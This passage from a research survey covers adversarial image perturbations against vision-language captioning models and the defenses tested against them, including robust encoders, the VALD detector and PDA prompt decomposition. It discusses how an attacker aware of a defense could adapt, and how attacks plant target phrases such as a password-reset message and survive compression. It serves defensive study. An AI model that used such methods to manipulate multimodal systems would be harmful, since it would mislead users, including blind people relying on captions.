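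Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD against three attacks in their standard form: two with access to the image encoder and M-Attack, which uses surrogates. None was designed to get past the detector. M-Attack comes closest, because it optimizes the perturbation over random crops and VALD uses crops among its altered copies. An attacker who knew about VALD could add a loss term that rewards similar features across all the altered copies, much as EOT does for noise. Good results against the standard attacks don't rule out that such an image might pass the first step and skip the rest of the defense.

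### Asking the question in other ways

PDA, by Xu and colleagues, changes the prompt and doesn't alter the image. A language model rephrases the user's request in several ways and breaks each version into simple questions, such as whether an object is present, what color it is or how many there are. It writes these questions without access to the image, so a perturbation can't influence them. The vision-language model answers the questions, and a language model combines the answers into a caption.

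Xu and colleagues report consistent gains in captioning, classification and question answering. They assume a white-box attacker with the model's parameters and gradients, but their perturbation targets the original question and not the rephrased ones, so the attacker does not know about the defense.

An attacker who knew about PDA could probably do better. A model like LLaVA answers every question from the same image features, so an attack that distorts them badly enough affects all the answers, however the questions are worded. The simpler prompt changes that Malik and colleagues tested did little without a robust encoder. PDA's specific questions might recover more, especially about parts of the scene that the attack didn't target.

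Xu and colleagues took the idea from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. For image classifiers, this can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size changes the answer. PDA has no such guarantee because it varies the text, not the image that the attacker altered. A majority vote is also hard to apply to captions because two correct captions may use different words.

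### What robustness costs

Robust encoders usually produce worse captions of clean images, and the loss grows with the budget used in training. Nguyen and colleagues trained FARE with two budgets and tested both versions in LLaVA on MSCOCO:

| Encoder | Clean CIDEr | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| FARE trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
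| FARE trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

Training with the smaller budget lowers the score on clean images by about 6 points and provides most of the benefit against attacks at 2/255. Doubling the budget lowers the clean score by another 7.5 points and raises the score at 4/255 by about 10. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If all attacks are at 4/255, the model trained with the larger budget has the higher average score only when more than about 43% of images are adversarial. But the average doesn't reflect how much harm a bad caption does, and a developer may accept many slightly worse captions to avoid one that sends a user to a malicious website.

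CIDEr may understate the loss of fine detail. In Malik and colleagues' tests, replacing the standard encoder with FARE's lowered CIDEr on clean MSCOCO images by 10%, but it lowered accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, by 28%, from 42.86% to 31.0%. With AdvXLCLIP-L, CIDEr fell by less than 1% and TextVQA accuracy by 9%. FARE also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object was in a picture. LLaVA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 86.35 to 77.06 on POPE, a test for invented objects. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it fell to 83.42.

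AdvXLCLIP-L avoids most of the loss in quality but requires far more computation to train. At any scale, adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eleven forward and backward passes per update instead of one. This adds up to a very large amount of computation on web-scale data, and LLaVA then has to be retrained to use the new features.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute. Cui and colleagues trained a small CLIP encoder on ImageNet with two consumer graphics cards. Training took 3.0 hours with FARE and 4.1 hours each with TeCoA and TRAG. The larger encoder in LLaVA would take longer. DAFT takes about 2% more time per training step than FARE, while CARE requires training two encoders at once.

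This work is done only once. A robust encoder the same size as the original adds no delay when the model is in use, and adding noise to an image takes almost no time. VALD and PDA, however, add work to every request.

VALD adds a modest amount of work on clean images. Out of 1,000 clean images, about 950 need one caption and 50 need eleven, for an average of 1.5 captions per image. The larger language model writes about 40 new captions. An attacked image that VALD detects always takes at least eleven captions, so attackers could slow a service down by sending images that look suspicious, even if those images don't fool the model.

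PDA's full version is slower. With five rephrased requests and four questions for each, it calls the vision-language model 20 times and a language model 27 times to answer one request. Xu and colleagues also offer versions that need less computation. The simplest skips the separate questions and takes a vote among the answers to the rephrased requests, which reduces the total from 47 calls to six.

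## How far can MSCOCO results be compared and generalized?

Success rates and CIDEr scores from different papers mostly can't be ranked against each other, even when all the images come from MSCOCO. The papers measure distortion in different units, choose targets of different difficulty and test different numbers of images. Comparisons are safer within one paper, where every model is tested on the same images with the same attack, but even those comparisons may not hold for other kinds of images.

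### Converting between distortion units

Chen, Zhang and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distortion of 2.213 for Show-and-Fool, or about 1.11 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale that Xu, Wu and colleagues use. Dividing by the square root of n, the number of color values in the image, gives the typical change to one value:

typical change = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

For Show-and-Fool's 299 × 299 images, √n is about 518, so the typical change is 1.11/518, or 0.0021, about half a brightness step.

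The same relation gives the largest ℓ2 distortion that an ℓ∞ budget allows:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√n

| Image size | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 1.52 | 6.09 | 12.17 |
| 299 × 299 | 2.03 | 8.12 | 16.25 |
| 336 × 336 | 2.28 | 9.13 | 18.26 |

An attack reaches these limits only if it changes every color value by the full budget. The limits grow with image size, so two papers that both use 4/255 may have different limits.

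An ℓ2 distortion can't be converted into a budget. With a distortion of 1.11, the largest change to any one value could be as small as 0.0021, if the attack spreads the change evenly, or as large as 1, if it concentrates the change in a few values. Show-and-Fool's average therefore can't be used to work out how many of its images would have met a budget of 1/255.

The distortion averages also cover different attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues included only successful ones, while Xu, Wu and colleagues also included failures. On the 4.2% of images where Show-and-Fool failed, the distortion reached 23.31 at the largest value of the balancing constant c. Including those final attempts would raise the overall average from 2.213 to about 3.1.

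### What a success rate leaves out

Four of the best-known results for targeted attacks come from very different tests:

| Source and captioner | Success rate | What counts as success | Size of the change | Images and targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, Show-and-Tell | 95.8% | Exact caption | Mean ℓ2 of 1.11, successes only | 1,000 images, one target each |
| Xu, Wu and colleagues, Show-Attend-and-Tell | 99.26% | Exact caption | Mean ℓ2 of 4.28, all attempts | 1,000 images, five targets each |
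| Schlarmann and Hein, OpenFlamingo | 51.66% | Output contains "Please reset your password" | At most 1/255 per value | 1,000 images, one target for all |
| *CaptionFool*, BLIP | 94% | Not defined, apparently one planted word | Seven squares of the image | 50 images, 11 ordinary words |

The second attack looks stronger than the first, but it changed the images about four times as much. When Xu, Wu and colleagues raised the penalty on distortion, the average distortion fell to 1.69 and the success rate fell to 94.02%, slightly below Show-and-Fool's. The captioners also differ, and Show-and-Tell is harder to control.

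Other choices affect the results as much. Schlarmann and Hein's success rate was only 4% for a longer target sentence. Show-and-Fool's was about 30 percentage points lower when Xu, Wu and colleagues tested it with a fixed balancing constant and a different margin. The choice of checkpoint can also change the result.

CIDEr scores have the same problem. Two 2026 papers put encoders from the FARE defense into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked it on 500 MSCOCO images with a budget of 4/255. Malik and colleagues reported a score of 67.22, while Nguyen and colleagues reported 40.9.

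Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224, so the encoders weren't identical. But the clean scores were fairly close, at 108.69 and 102.4, and the larger images gave the attacker more pixels to change. The difference in scores under attack is probably due mainly to the attacks themselves. Malik and colleagues' figure comes from a single run of APGD, while Nguyen and colleagues used several rounds of attack.

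The difference is large enough that a reader comparing the two papers could conclude that a larger perturbation does less harm. In Malik and colleagues' single run at 8/255, FARE scored 48.55, higher than Nguyen and colleagues' score at 4/255.

Even the drop from the clean score to the attacked score can compare results on different sets of images. Nguyen and colleagues computed clean scores on all the images but attacked scores on a random 500, because attacks take much longer than captioning.

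### How much could be chance?

*CaptionFool*'s attack inserted the word "wires" into the captions of 47 of its 50 test images (94%) by altering seven squares in each image. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a proportion's uncertainty, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 98%. If the 50 images are a random sample, the rate on all such images could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

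The attack succeeded on all 50 images for "cake" and on 46 for "balloon". That gap could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that "cake" is easier to plant. With three squares, however, the rates were 10% for "wires" and 78% for "balloon", a gap too wide to be chance.

Pooling the results for eleven words on 50 images gives 550 attacks, but they provide less evidence than attacks on 550 different images would. An image that is easy to attack with "cake" may also be easy to attack with "wires". Malik and colleagues' long targeted attacks also reused images, pairing 25 images with three captions each. If all 75 attacks had succeeded, the confidence interval would start at 95% for independent attacks, but at only 87% if the three attacks on each image always succeeded or failed together.

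A sample of 1,000 images gives a much more precise estimate. Show-and-Fool's 95.8% success rate has a confidence interval of about 94.4% to 96.9%. That is narrow enough to show that the attack nearly always works, but too wide to show that the loss function with this rate is better than the other one, which reached 95.4%.

Schlarmann and Hein's paper shows that CIDEr scores can vary considerably with sample size. Their untargeted attack, with a budget of 1/255 and 500 steps, left OpenFlamingo with a score of 9.59 on 1,000 images, but 15.72 in a side experiment with the same settings on 100 images. Part of this gap may arise because CIDEr calculates the weight of each word sequence from the captions in the test set. A sequence that occurs in the references of only one image gets a factor of log 1,000, or 6.9, in the larger set and log 100, or 4.6, in the smaller one. Common words therefore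 count for relatively more in the smaller set, and a wrong caption is likely to share some of them with the references.

### Whose photographs are these?

Many captioning models were trained on MSCOCO, so an attack on its images tests them on the everyday scenes they handle best, with short captions in the style of their training data.

Blind people are among the main users of automatic captions, and their photographs look different from those in MSCOCO. In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) collected five captions for each of 39,181 pictures that blind people took with VizWiz, a phone app that sends photographs to sighted helpers. Text appears in 63% of the pictures. For 31.5%, at least one of the five caption writers considered the quality too poor to recognize the content.

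The captions are also longer, averaging 13.0 words compared with 11.3 in MSCOCO, and contain more nouns and adjectives. The two collections share only 54.4% of their 3,000 most common words.

Gurari and colleagues tested three captioners that had led the MSCOCO rankings. Without any attack, the captioners' CIDEr scores on these pictures were between 18.9 and 20.2. Training the same designs on VizWiz captions raised the scores to between 48.2 and 61.2, which means that much of the problem was the mismatch with MSCOCO and not only the quality of the photographs.

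A fall in CIDEr would be a poor measure of an attack on such a captioner. If the score starts at 19, it can't fall by more than 19 points, however harmful the new captions are. A targeted attack could still replace a vague or mistaken description with a convincing but false one, which a blind user can't check against the picture.

These users' own photographs are also much harder to attack than other people's pictures that they encounter online. The phone sends the users' photographs straight to the service, so an attacker would have to put something like a printed patch in front of the camera.

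### Do the results hold on other images?

Flickr30k is the most common second test, and it mostly confirms the MSCOCO results. Malik and colleagues compared eight encoders under their staged attack at 8/255, and the order of robustness was the same on both datasets. The share of the clean score that survived the attack was slightly lower on Flickr30k, at 42% instead of 44% for AdvXLCLIP-L and 12% instead of 16% for FARE. Like MSCOCO, Flickr30k contains everyday photographs from Flickr, so this shows only that the results carry over to similar pictures.

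Tests that use questions instead of captions often reuse MSCOCO photographs. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) compares 14 earlier collections of questions about images, and at least ten of them took some or all of their pictures from MSCOCO. Those ten include VQA v2, which is widely used in robustness tests, and Visual Genome, the source of the images in the attack on DenseCap. Good results on both MSCOCO captions and VQA v2 questions therefore don't provide evidence from two independent sets of pictures.

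The VizWiz photographs are a more independent check, although researchers have mainly attacked models' answers to blind users' questions about them rather than captions. With a perturbation budget of 1/255 and no example images in the prompt, Schlarmann and Hein lowered OpenFlamingo's accuracy on these questions from 17.94% to 3.05%, so the attack doesn't depend on tidy MSCOCO scenes.

The ranking of defenses, however, may depend on the dataset. The table shows Malik and colleagues' results for the FARE and AdvXL-H encoders. The attacked scores are for the staged attack at 8/255:

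| Test | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | AdvXL-H, clean | AdvXL-H, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO captions (CIDEr) | 108.69 | 17.91 | 106.33 | 43.90 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 66.42 | 8.15 | 59.46 | 21.95 |
| VQA v2 questions (accuracy, %) | 67.10 | 19.12 | 65.78 | 30.32 |
| VizWiz questions (accuracy, %) | 43.65 | 23.91 | 40.41 | 23.65 |

AdvXL-H is far ahead on the first three tests, but its advantage disappears on VizWiz. Under a single run of APGD at 8/255, FARE leads on VizWiz with 33.89% to AdvXL-H's 27.89%.

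This may be due to either the photographs or the answers. Schlarmann and Hein noticed that the ten human answers to a VizWiz question often include "unanswerable" alongside accurate ones. An attacked model that responds "unanswerable" could therefore still get credit, which it wouldn't in captioning. Captioning VizWiz photographs under the same attacks would help separate the two explanations.

### Satellite and medical images

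The evidence for satellite images comes from classification. Nguyen and colleagues tested CLIP encoders on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labeled by land use. Without an attack, the standard encoder classified 62.6% of the images correctly, while FARE's encoder, trained with a budget of 4/255, classified 18.3% correctly. On ImageNet, whose images FARE's encoder was trained on, its accuracy was only 4.5 percentage points below the standard encoder's, and using it in LLaVA lowered the clean MSCOCO score by 11%. MSCOCO scores can therefore greatly understate how much a defense reduces performance on unusual images.

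The results on PCAM, a set of microscope images of tissue, show that a robust score can be misleading. PCAM has only two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time. FARE's encoder was right on 50.0% of clean images and 50.2% of attacked ones, so its stable accuracy is not evidence that it resisted the attack. The standard encoder scored only 52.0% on clean images, so it also had almost no accuracy above chance for an attack to reduce.

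Medical vision-language models seem vulnerable. *SoK* (2024), a review of security research on healthcare AI, includes an attack on a medical model that answers questions about scans. The attack used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to push the model toward a chosen wrong answer, and it worked on all three types of medical image tested. *When Background Matters* (2026) gives examples of misleading diagnoses from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller models, on images ranging from mammograms to chest X-rays. But it attributes them to altered text, so they are weak evidence about altered images.

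None of these experiments measures captions, and a medical report is much longer and more specialized than an MSCOCO caption. An attack on a long description can also make one important statement false while leaving twenty others correct, which would hardly change an average score for the whole text.

### What happens when people share the image?

In most experiments, the captioner receives the exact image the attacker made. On the web, a site may compress or resize the image first, and a user may share a screenshot instead of the file.

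JPEG compression stores an image's fine detail less precisely, which can erase a faint perturbation. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) tested this on image classifiers. Compression often restored the correct label after a small perturbation from the fast gradient sign method, but failed as the perturbation grew.

Newer attacks on captioners can still work after at least light compression. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) presents a single pattern that works on many images. After JPEG compression at quality 90 out of 100, the pattern still succeeded in 94.2% of captioning attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 85.4% for a rival method. Quality 90 preserves most of an image's detail, so this doesn't show that the pattern would work after the stronger compression that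 some websites may apply.

Resizing has a similar effect, because it averages neighboring pixels. Suppose a site halves the width and height of an image, so that each new pixel is the average of four old ones. If the attack changed those four by +2, −2, +2 and −2 brightness steps, the changes cancel. If it raised all four by 2, the new pixel is still 2 steps too bright. Resizing should therefore weaken fine noise more than broad patterns.

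This is inferred from how resizing works. The captioning studies cited here don't isolate the effect of resizing or screenshots, so it is unclear how many of the faintest attacks would still work after ordinary sharing. Perturbations of 1/255 are probably the most fragile.

But an attacker can prepare for such processing, as some attacks already do for noise. For example, M-Attack uses random crops, so its perturbations have to work after one kind of resizing. The altered images that fooled three chatbots through their ordinary websites also still worked after whatever processing those sites applied to uploaded files.

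### Has anyone been harmed?

No study cited here documents a real incident in which an altered image made a captioner mislead someone. The false news and malicious links that Schlarmann and Hein describe are hypothetical, as is the burglar with a printed patch. *CaptionFool* mentions one real event, from 2016, when Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because it had learned to produce hateful statements. But Tay learned these from users' messages, not from altered images.

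Researchers have fooled commercial products, but that is different from harming the people who use them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports that in one early test, Dong and colleagues altered images to mislead Google's Bard chatbot and succeeded on 22% of image descriptions. Gurari and colleagues note that Facebook and Microsoft were already offering automatic captions to blind users by 2020, so attackers have had captioning services to target for years.

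The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. People can't see a faint perturbation, and a false caption looks like an ordinary mistake. To recognize an attack, someone would have to save the exact file and compare it with the original, or notice that slight changes to the file produce very different captions.
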